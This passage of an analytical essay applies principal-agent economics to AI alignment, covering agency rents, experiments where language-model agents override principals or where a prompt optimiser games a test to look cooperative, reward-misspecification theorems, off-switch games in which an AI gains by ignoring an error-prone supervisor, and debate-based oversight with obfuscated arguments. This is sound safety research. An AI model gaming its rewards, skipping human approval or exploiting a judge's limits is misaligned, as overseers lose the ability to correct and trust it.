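Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked several economists and Christiano about the dispute. Christiano told them that his scenario does not require unusually large rents. People might even become richer in absolute terms, much as China's rise makes Americans richer if there is no conflict. He worries that AI systems would accumulate ordinary rents, gain a growing share of influence over the future, and perhaps use it against people. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who spends their wages on a gun and later shoots the employer, which is very bad for the employer but is not an agency rent. They conclude that agency research does not contradict Christiano's scenario but cannot show that it is plausible.

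They concede that Hanson's reading was reasonable given how Christiano worded the post. They also report an objection from Ben Garfinkel, who noted that since the industrial revolution people have relied on more and more proxies and pursued them harder, while life has kept getting better. Christiano describes how this trend might reverse but gives no way to tell when.

It is also unclear what it would mean for a model to earn a rent. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could take the place of wages, though a system that its owner switches off after each task could not easily save it. Rents might grow as tasks become harder to monitor, or shrink because AI systems are easy to copy and the copies could compete for the same work. The post originally said that agents *will* get some rents, but the wording was changed to *could* after a reader asked why competition would not eliminate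 them.

Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a system far more capable than any other does something catastrophic that its designers never anticipated. In Stuart Russell's version, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it develops a catalyst that does this but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Almost all agency models exclude such cases because they assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model in which the principal unknowingly rewards a disaster. He thought economists had paid little attention to this result because it follows so directly from the assumptions.

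Models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent were also rare. In 2020, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers with such models, even after asking several contract theorists. Economists more often study a capable firm that profits from a customer's mistakes, with the firm as principal. Carlier and Davidson's post does not explain how they searched, so it is hard to know what they may have missed.

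They add that the results are brittle. They quote a contract theory textbook, which says economists have found very few general results about the best contract, even for the basic hidden-action problem. The example with the project worth 20 is also brittle, since the agent's rent disappears if pay can be negative.

Most of these models assume that courts enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong argued that this undermines Hanson's objection, because institutions may be unable to restrain advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson worry less, because they expect people to stop using AI systems they cannot hold to an agreement. This seems too optimistic for work that is hard to check, because people may not notice that a system has broken the agreement. They might also notice but keep using the system if it is useful enough. But the concern about enforcement depends on taking the contract literally. If the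 "contract" is the reward in training, no court is needed, because the training algorithm applies the reward automatically.

Hanson replied in the comments under their post. He wrote that he had asked those who think AI is radically different to make the case, and had not called agency research strong evidence against high rents. He dismissed the complaint about brittle models because people could make it about any theory in any field. He added that many real principals do not know what their agents can do, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it explained a large share of real agency failures. One of the two authors answered that the economists they had consulted thought they learned little from such models. A separate reply to Hanson conceded that the Bostrom and Yudkowsky scenario needs far more unawareness than ordinary human cases, which counts against it, but said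 that a sudden and very large gap in intelligence could produce that much.

Hanson is right that unrealistic assumptions do not discredit a whole field. But the two assumptions in question, a known list of actions and a principal who reasons at least as well as the agent, matter most here. Models cannot show how much harm would come from a possible cause they leave out. The record of real delegation, including frauds and coups, would be better evidence for Hanson, but neither he nor his critics count the cases.

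### Whose agent a model is

Participants in the dispute treat people as a single principal, although people often want different things. LaCroix counts the choice of principal as a separate source of misalignment, alongside objectives and information. A system can have a poor objective, have the right objective but produce work that nobody can verify, or do good work that people can check but that benefits some of them at the expense of others.

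All three problems occur in his example of predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen so that police can patrol there. Nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. More patrols in an area lead to more arrests there, which make the area look more dangerous and bring more patrols. The biased records also hide what is happening from developers and police. The residents, who are affected most, have the least power to correct the software.

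LaCroix calls everyone who builds, runs, regulates, profits from or uses a system its "shareholders", and those it affects its "stakeholders". He expects the most serious misalignment where the two groups are different people. In the drug review, the developer wants the customer to come back, the official wants a conclusion that is easy to defend, and patients want to know whether the drug will harm their livers. A confident, well-organised review could please the developer and the official and still be bad for patients. Training adds another group, the people whose comparisons the reward model learned to predict.

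A model can therefore be aligned with one principal and misaligned with another, and LaCroix thinks it makes no sense to call a complex system simply "aligned". Any values that all of humanity shares would be too abstract to guide a system. Ordinary training on human comparisons tends to average out disagreements, though he acknowledges methods that preserve them. He also warns that fixing one source of misalignment can worsen another. For instance, taking more people's interests into account makes the objective harder to specify.

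He predicts that alignment will get harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which has a narrow aim and few principals. But AlphaFold's developers could also train and test it on many protein structures that scientists had already determined. Its success fits equally well with the simpler explanation that systems are easier to align when their results are easy to check.

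LaCroix concludes that alignment is ultimately a problem of governance, which calls for institutions that can negotiate among the people concerned. Such an institution could decide that patients' interests come first, but it would still need someone able to judge whether the review was right about the drug.

### Language models in agency games

A comment under Hanson's post pointed to *Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023), an experiment that gave agents based on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a simple online shopping task involving a conflict with the principal. Both agents overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier training. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment illustrates how a model trained by one principal can bring something like interests to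 its work for another.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested newer models in a game about team effort. In the basic version, two agents each have a list of options with visible values, and one option on each list is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by paying for a query and giving up the chance to earn a reward of its own. The agent that made the query can then post an anonymous warning. The team succeeds only if both agents end up choosing their best safe option. With a query cost of 0.10, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 78% of the time, Muse Spark 1.1 22% of the time, and Fable 5 never. Random valid choices succeeded about 12% of the time, while eight of the fourteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, never succeeded. Some failures came from answers in the wrong format.

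To test the economic prediction more directly, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script and varied the share of the team's reward that went to the model. Team success was worth 1 in total. A model that ignored its partner earned 0.35, and a query cost k but guaranteed that the team succeeded. A model with share α therefore gains from a query only if

α > 0.35 + k.

When k is 0.10, the threshold is 0.45. A model with a share of 0.40 would lose 0.05 by making the query, although the two agents together would gain. This is the standard problem of moral hazard in teams, in which one agent makes an effort alone but others get most of the benefit.

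Each model made 3,015 decisions. Across nine query costs, the share at which GPT-5.6 Sol began to query differed from the prediction by only 0.013 on average, compared with 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. However, Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying left it worse off, and Opus did so in 46.3%, even though both showed that they understood the payoffs perfectly. In explaining their choices, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized protecting the partner from the unsafe option.

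The economic model predicted the behaviour of some AI models well and others badly, and a single AI model could also behave inconsistently. Fable 5 almost always helped the scripted partner, but in the full game it made the query only 27% of the time. Its behaviour seems to depend on how the situation is set up, so it is hard to assign it a fixed set of interests.

These tests describe the payoffs in the prompt, so they show how a trained model responds to an incentive it reads about, not how a reward in training would change it. (Other experiments suggest that training can teach models to please whoever grades them.) Malenfant also trained some open-weight models. Imitating scripted examples raised the team success rate of the small model SmolLM3-3B from 0.9% to 64.7%. But the person who wrote the script knew what the agents should do, which a principal facing hidden action often does not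 know.

A further experiment, closer to training on results alone, used an optimiser that had each model repeatedly rewrite its own instructions based on its scores. Muse Spark's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its use of queries fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on the fact that the most valuable option was always the unsafe one, which let the model choose the second-best option without asking. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success with the new instructions fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. Without the new instructions, Muse Spark scored 89% and 100% in the same two tests. Anyone who looked only at the original scores would have concluded that the agents had learned to cooperate.

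Malenfant then changed the optimiser to give credit for a query only when the query improved the outcome. The optimiser checked this by replaying the same situation with different hidden facts. Muse Spark went back to making queries and succeeded every time in all three versions of the game. This method works because the experimenter controls the hidden facts and can replay the situation with different ones. The official cannot run the same check, because there is no second version of the world in which the drug does damage the liver.

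In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study a business that sells AI services. Customers commonly pay per token, a token being a small piece of text, and cannot see how the provider produced the answer. The provider can profit from needlessly long reasoning or from quietly using a cheaper model. Sreenivas and Larson consider paying the provider a share α of the value of the result instead. The provider then chooses a model and a number of tokens x. Accuracy rises with x towards a ceiling M, according to

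q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where k is now the speed at which accuracy approaches the ceiling. The provider earns αq(x) minus the cost of the tokens. (For some models they also add a fixed number of tokens that the model uses before it gets anything right.) A low share makes the cheap model more profitable, and above some threshold the provider may switch to the better one.

They estimated these curves from the performance of real models on mathematics problems. A small Llama model levels off at 50% accuracy and a larger one at 82%, and they set the larger one's price per token at four times the smaller one's. The predicted threshold is a share of 0.367. Their formulas imply that a customer who wants the small model should offer a share of about 0.14, which yields 43% accuracy and leaves the customer with a value of 37. The customer does better by offering 0.367, which yields about 70% accuracy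 and leaves a value of 45. The provider then earns about 14 more than its tokens cost, an agency rent.

Sreenivas and Larson tested the predictions by having a simple trial-and-error algorithm play the provider. It learned to switch models at 0.409, compared with a predicted 0.367, and its switching points for most other pairs of models were also within about 10 to 15% of the predictions. A second algorithm, playing the customer, learned to offer close to the best share. These results show that simple algorithms can learn the predicted strategies, but not that real companies follow them. The researchers chose most of the prices so that a threshold would exist, and gave the provider's algorithm inputs that matched the form of their equations.

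The agent here is a business with revenue and costs, so it fits the traditional theory well. The language model is only the technology it uses. The payment also depends on accuracy, which Sreenivas and Larson measure with an answer key. They leave tasks without an answer key to future research. The official could offer the seller of the drug review the same kind of contract, but would not know how accurate the review was and therefore how much to pay.

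## Mathematical models of rewards that leave something out

In the multitask model, a bonus for one activity draws a worker away from another that nobody measures, because the worker wants to put in only so much effort overall. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a similar result for an AI system whose effort is not limited. In its model, the world's resources are limited instead, such as users' attention or the space on a page.

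### A reward that covers two of four goals

A state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the principal values. The principal's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. C(s), which measures how far a state exceeds the available resources, also rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ. The principal rewards the AI system for only J < L of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to increase that reward. The reward rises with each of those J attributes, as the principal's utility does.

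Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these attributes can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the system begins with high diversity and well-being.

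| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what the designer hoped. Squaring makes each attribute harder to increase the more of it there already is, so a small loss of diversity and well-being allows a large gain in revenue and engagement. The best possible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), but the reward can still rise from there, so the system continues. By the end, it gives up a combined 2 points of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 points of reward.

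### The two theorems

The first theorem shows that if the state converges to a point z, every attribute k that the reward omits ends at its lower bound, so zₖ = bₖ. Otherwise the system could lower attribute k further and spend the freed resources on something the reward covers. Diversity and well-being therefore end at 0 in the example. Reaching the lower bound may be harmless, however.

The second theorem gives the condition under which it is a disaster. Take the set of possible states that are worth at least u to the principal:

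G(u) = {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two statements are equivalent:

- G(u) is compact for every u.
- For every u, every continuous reward that increases with each of the J < L attributes it covers, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that if bₖ < B, complete optimisation ends with utility no higher than u.

*Compact* here means closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Since u can be any number, however low, an incomplete reward can be arbitrarily harmful if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

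The proof in this direction starts from the state in G(u) with the highest reward, which exists if G(u) is compact. From there, the system can raise the reward further by slightly lowering an omitted attribute and raising a rewarded one. The new state has a higher reward than any state in G(u), so it must lie outside G(u) and be worth less than u. A system that increases the reward as far as it can will therefore leave the set of good states, whichever attributes the designer chose to reward.

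The floor of 0 kept the damage small in the recommendation example. Suppose well-being has no floor, revenue and well-being both start at 0, and the system is rewarded only for revenue. The first point of revenue lowers well-being by 1 point, the second by 2, the third by 4, and so on. Ten points of revenue then lower well-being by 1,023 points, for a total of −1,013. If well-being could not fall below −7, the system would stop at 3 points of revenue and a total of −4. If every point of revenue lowered well-being by exactly 1 point, the total would stay at 0. In that case G(u) is not compact for u ≤ 0, and an incomplete reward does no harm.

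### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem depends on tradeoffs between the attributes. As in the multitask model, leaving an attribute out of the reward matters less when the same work improves both that attribute and the rewarded ones. Reading a trial closely, for example, would improve both the references and the judgement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that opportunities to improve both eventually run out.

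They also assume complete optimisation, meaning that the system reaches the highest possible reward, or increases it without limit if there is no highest. Real training stops earlier, which can be enough to avoid the harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* tested a wide range of environments and rewards and found that true performance often fell once optimisation of an imperfect reward passed a critical point. Optimisation helps before that point, but it is hard to know where the point is.

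A developer can also keep a system close to an earlier version whose behaviour is acceptable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a lower bound on how much the true reward changes in that case. Optimising this bound instead of the proxy reward prevents reward hacking, but sometimes the bound cannot guarantee any improvement even though a better policy exists.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, keep the assumption of a fixed reward but drop the division into covered and omitted attributes. They ask how much information about the designer's wishes a safe reward must contain. An untrained robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. An extremely capable robot that maximises a random reward would rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic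 if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two cases. To stay above the threshold, the reward must carry at least

D / A

bits of information about what the designer wants. A is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures how far the threshold lies above what a system would typically achieve with a random reward.

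Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the benchmark for a random reward is 0.001, and A is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits and the reward must contain about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A comparison between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues consider much more extreme values. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that it might take terabytes to specify one safe outcome, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes because most would be unattainable. These figures are illustrations, not estimates from data.

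The result also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but the values of different groups are still unrelated. Human preferences are surely more regular than this, so a model could learn more from each example than the bound implies. I therefore treat the theorem as a clear account of how competence can be dangerous, not as an estimate of how much feedback developers need.

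They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the reward contains, some reward and some limited degree of optimisation lead to a better outcome than the harmless starting point. In the recommendation example, too, the best state comes partway through optimisation. The law proves that a good stopping point exists but gives no way to find it.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Goodhart's law* is now usually the broader claim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four forms:

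- *Regressional*: choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019).
- *Extremal*: very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the measure and the goal may no longer go together.
- *Causal*: the person using the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher simply changes the test scores.
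- *Adversarial*: someone with different goals exploits the measure, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

The recommendation example is closest to the extremal form, since trading diversity for revenue was worthwhile at first but became harmful when taken further. Any inexact measure produces the regressional form, but the effect is often mild. The highest scorer is worse than its score suggests, but it may still be better than the alternatives.

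The harm from optimising an imperfect measure depends on how large its errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak version of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, with long tails favouring Goodhart's law. This suggests that, of two judges with the same average accuracy, one who is slightly wrong about everything may be safer to train against than one who is nearly always right but occasionally gives top marks to something terrible.

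### Updating the reward and limiting side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to give up the fixed reward. The principal looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and either changes the reward or switches the system off. To choose what to reward, the principal needs each attribute's *sensitivity*, which is roughly the utility that one more unit of resources would buy:

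(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

In the recommendation example, this sensitivity equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designer should reward the first two. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and the designer should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that rewarding the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement over small steps, provided that the system changes the world slowly enough for the principal to react and doesn't waste resources. Without the condition on waste, a system might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

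The second remedy limits side effects by making the system keep every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain in reward is then a real gain. In the example, though, all the resources are already in use, so the system can't improve anything while holding diversity and well-being at 7, and the total stays at 16.

The two remedies work better together. At each step the principal rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the others fixed. Rewarding revenue and diversity moves the system from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18. Rewarding engagement and well-being then moves it to (5, 5, 5, 5). Under further assumptions about the shapes of U and C, this procedure always converges to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a system hold a large and unknown set of attributes fixed.

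A more basic difficulty for weak supervisors is that the model assumes the principal sees the full state of the world at every check. But the designer left well-being out of the reward because it was hard to measure, and the measured numbers keep improving after (5, 5, 5, 5). Updating the reward helps with things people forgot to specify but can recognise when they go wrong, and much less with things they cannot check.

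### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI system receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. The AI has to work this out from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others introduced the idea in 2016 under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* shows how a system in this approach can treat a designer's written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and remain unsure about what they wanted in others.

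The person and the AI both have a reason to communicate. A person who knows that the AI is learning will choose informative actions, and the AI should interpret them with that in mind. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that computing the best strategies exactly is still too slow to do while a system is running, and gives an exact solution for problems in which a single step can settle the AI's uncertainty. Approximate methods can handle larger problems. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system called AssistanceZero that gave effective help in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

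Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study assistance games played over many rounds. In each round the person learns what is wanted and acts, the AI sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The researchers' algorithms run efficiently and eventually earn at least about 63% of what the best pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. Halving the average shortfall from the 63% level takes roughly sixteen times as many rounds, or four times as many if the person and the AI agree on a code beforehand.

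The AI in this model never observes what the person wants, but it does observe the true reward after every round, which the official could not supply. An AI that is uncertain about the goal still needs reliable feedback.

### When it pays to defer to a person

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a small assistance game to study whether an AI would let a person switch it off. The AI can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that doing nothing is worth 0. Acting without asking yields

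0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

A person who always knows whether the action is good would approve it only when it is, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. The AI gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI with this goal never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and strictly gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

Now let the person err at rate e, whichever kind of action it is. Deferring yields

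0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. A person who is wrong 45% of the time does better than a coin toss, but the AI does better still by ignoring them, since its own best guess is wrong only 40% of the time. More generally, if the possible gain and loss are equal and the AI thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, deferring pays only if e is below 1 − p. At p = 0.95 the person must be wrong less than 5% of the time. As a system gets more confident, its supervisor has to be more accurate to keep any influence.

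This is a problem when the AI is overconfident. Suppose it believes that p is 0.95 when p is really 0.6, and the person errs 20% of the time. The AI expects 9 from acting and 7.5 from deferring, so it acts, but acting is really worth 2 and deferring 4. Making the AI as unsure as possible does not solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an underconfident system is ineffective, and they find that the loss in value grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

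The type of error also matters. In their model of an imperfect person, mistakes are most common when little is at stake. On a hard-to-supervise task, a supervisor may instead make most mistakes on bad work that looks good. If the supervisor approves every action, good or bad, deferring yields 6 − 4 = 2, the same as acting without asking. The AI would lose nothing by leaving the off switch connected, but the supervisor would never use it when it was needed.

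An AI can also be wrong about what people might care about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a system that infers a person's preferences from their orders. If the person makes mistakes and the system's model of them is correct, the system can do better by sometimes disobeying. But in simulations, a system whose model left out some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm and made the system more obedient. So leaving something out can do harm in an AI's model of human preferences as well as in a reward. Milli and colleagues suggest having the system obey at first and check whether the orders make sense under any preferences it can represent. If many do not, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying.

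Even a supervisor who makes no mistakes may know less than the AI. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a user who wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

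| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user should approve only on version 2.0, and the average value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even when the user is perfectly rational and the AI shares their goals, the user can be better off if the AI sometimes acts without asking.

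Garber and colleagues prove that an AI never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows, and that a person who knows everything the AI knows can always make the decision. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can sometimes make the AI defer less. These results assume that the AI aims to benefit the person, but training on an imperfect judge's verdicts may not produce that aim. The official cannot tell whether a model skips approval because it knows better or for some other reason.

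If the AI can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely have the final say. In the drug review, the AI would have to explain all the discarded papers and what they imply to someone who is not a pharmacologist. A short summary is not a reliable substitute, because Garber and colleagues show that allowing limited communication can also lead the AI to defer less.

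## Theory of supervising work too hard to check directly

The official cannot take in everything the AI knows about the drug, and a short summary may mislead. The proposals in this section therefore have AI models do part of the judging and leave a person only questions small enough to answer correctly. In practice, a reward model would often answer in the person's place. The proposals differ in how they turn those answers into a training signal for the whole piece of work.

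### Splitting up the task

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed *iterated amplification* in 2018. A person splits a question that is too hard to answer alone into smaller questions, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines the replies. The combined answer should be better than anything the person or one copy could produce alone. The developer then trains the model to give that answer directly, and the person uses the improved model in the next round. If every question splits into ten, an answer after three rounds rests on up to 1,000 small judgements, although nobody has made all of them for any one question.

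For the drug review, the official could ask one copy which trials measured liver enzymes and another why patients dropped out of the registry. But the official would still need some knowledge of pharmacology to choose the questions and weigh the replies.

*Recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and others also proposed in 2018, trains helpers for the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as training agents with human feedback on simpler subproblems, then using those agents on harder ones. The developer might first train a model to check a trial's statistics, a task whose results a statistician can judge. The official would use that helper to compare two drug reviews, a reward model would learn from the comparisons, and a new model would train against the reward model. The person only has to judge answers, whereas in amplification they have to assemble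 them. The model can therefore find answers that nobody would have put together, but also ones that merely look good to an official with helpers.

### Critiques and rewards for single steps

A simpler form of help is a critique. One model does the work, a second lists its faults, and the judge scores the work after reading the list. The second model is rewarded for faults that the judge accepts, which also gives it a reason to invent some. A third model can then criticise the critique. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, note that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has already used this arrangement on proofs. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes critique, debate and prover-verifier games as three families of oversight methods, and says most such methods aim to help a judge find errors. A critique could tell the official that the review left out a trial,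 but the official would have to decide whether the omission mattered.

*Process-based supervision* rewards the steps of the work instead of the result. Suppose a ten-step calculation contains two errors that cancel out. A judge who sees only the result gives it full marks, but a judge who scores the steps approves eight, and training reinforces only those. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main approaches to making AI agents trustworthy. Process-based supervision deals directly with hidden action, since the model gains nothing from a good result reached by means the judge would reject. However, the model can't learn steps whose value the judge fails to see. For example, human judges would have scored AlphaGo Zero's moves badly, even though they won games.

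The official could reward the model for searching every trial registry and for writing down why it excluded each study. This would show which studies it excluded, but someone would still have to judge the reasons.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method in which one model defends an answer and another attacks it. A judge picks the winner, and the loser loses as much reward as the winner gains. Both debaters can be copies of the same model, so that neither is more capable.

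Suppose the two models dispute the total of a ledger with 1,024 rows. The defender gives 51,340, the critic disputes it, and the judge has no time to add up all the rows. The defender must then state a total for each half, say 26,000 and 25,340, and the critic chooses which half to dispute. The defender splits that half in the same way. After ten splits only one row is left, and the judge checks the defender's figure for it against the ledger.

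If the defender's total is wrong, at least one of the two half-totals must also be wrong, because two correct halves would add up to the correct total. A critic who can add chooses a wrong half every time, so the error is still there at the last row. If the total and all the partial totals are right, the critic has no error to find and the judge sees a correct row. The judge only has to check the last row and confirm that each pair of halves adds up. Training on wins and losses then rewards true totals, although the judge never finds out what the total is.

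In the drug review, the defender would split the claim that the drug is harmless into claims about the trials, the registry and the five cases of liver failure. A critic who doubted the dismissal of the five cases would focus the debate on them. The official might end up deciding only whether one patient's hospital notes mention hepatitis, which requires much less knowledge of pharmacology.

In the ledger example, the most persuasive answer is also the true one, but this may not hold elsewhere. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes rating a debate design by how accurate its most persuasive answer is.

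### What a limited judge can decide

Irving, Christiano and Amodei also analyzed debate with a judge that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. They proved that if both debaters play optimally, this judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. A judge who hears only one side can decide problems in NP, where a "yes" has a proof short enough to check. PSPACE includes all of NP, and researchers believe it is much larger.

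*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches the proof, which uses the same halving as the ledger example. A computer with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so any computation that ends must do so within 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. The defender states what the memory contained halfway through, and the critic says which half has the mistake. They then repeat this on that half. After about 100 rounds, a single step remains, and the judge can check it.

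*Cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent about an earlier claim, extends the result to NEXP, a still larger class whose problems can need exponentially long proofs.

Both results rest on assumptions that no real debate meets:

- The debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic knows which half is wrong even if working it out takes 10³⁰ steps.
- Both of them play optimally, which training can only approximate.
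- The question breaks down into steps the judge can check, and the judge checks the last one correctly.

### How little the judge has to read

A debate about a long computation can be very long, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge needs to look at very little of it. The defender writes out every intermediate result, the critic points to one that doesn't follow from those before it, and the judge checks only that one. For the ledger, the defender would write the running total after each row, and the critic would name a row, which takes 10 bits if there are 1,024 rows. The judge would read those bits, the row, and the running totals before and after it.

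In general, if a computation has s elementary logical steps, the judge reads at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. The logarithm is the length of the critic's pointer, and the other 3 bits are the two inputs and the output of the disputed step. A million steps require 23 bits, and a million million require 43. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate can decide everything in PSPACE with a number of bits that grows only like the logarithm of the input's length, and they give a figure of about 20 for an input of a million bits. The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer can depend on any of the n bits of the input, the judge must read at least about log₂(n) bits, and choosing at random which ones to read saves at most about three.

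These numbers count bits, which are a poor guide to how long checking would take a person. Checking one logical step takes no thought, whereas deciding whether a registry's missing patients bias its results might take an expert a week. The analysis also again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether such low counts are still possible when the debaters' computing power is limited, or when the judge is something like a language model, whose procedure nobody can write down.

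### Flaws that neither debater can find

The ledger debate works because the critic can add up the rows. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described what happens when the critic has no comparable way to find the error. The defender gives a 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion. One step is wrong, but all of them look plausible and neither debater can tell which one it is. The critic may know that the conclusion is false, and therefore that some step is wrong, but has to name the step, and a random guess would be right about once in 1,000 debates.

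This is an *obfuscated argument*. If the judge sides with the defender whenever the critic fails to find a flaw, the false conclusion wins 99.9% of the time. If the judge distrusts every argument that long, true conclusions that need 1,000 steps lose too. The judge can't tell the two apart because the critic can't point to an error in either.

For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. The defender claims that it is prime, divides the possible divisors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and says of each range that it contains no divisor. All but one of these statements are true. Standard tests can quickly show that the number is not prime, but they don't reveal a divisor, and finding one for a number this large is far beyond anything anyone has done. The critic could show the judge the test in this case, but in pharmacology its doubt might come from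 a pattern across thousands of drugs that it can't turn into an argument the official could follow.

A debater can defend an obfuscated argument without knowing where the flaw is, so it doesn't have to be more capable than the critic, which doesn't know either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) notes that such arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

### Debaters with limited computing power

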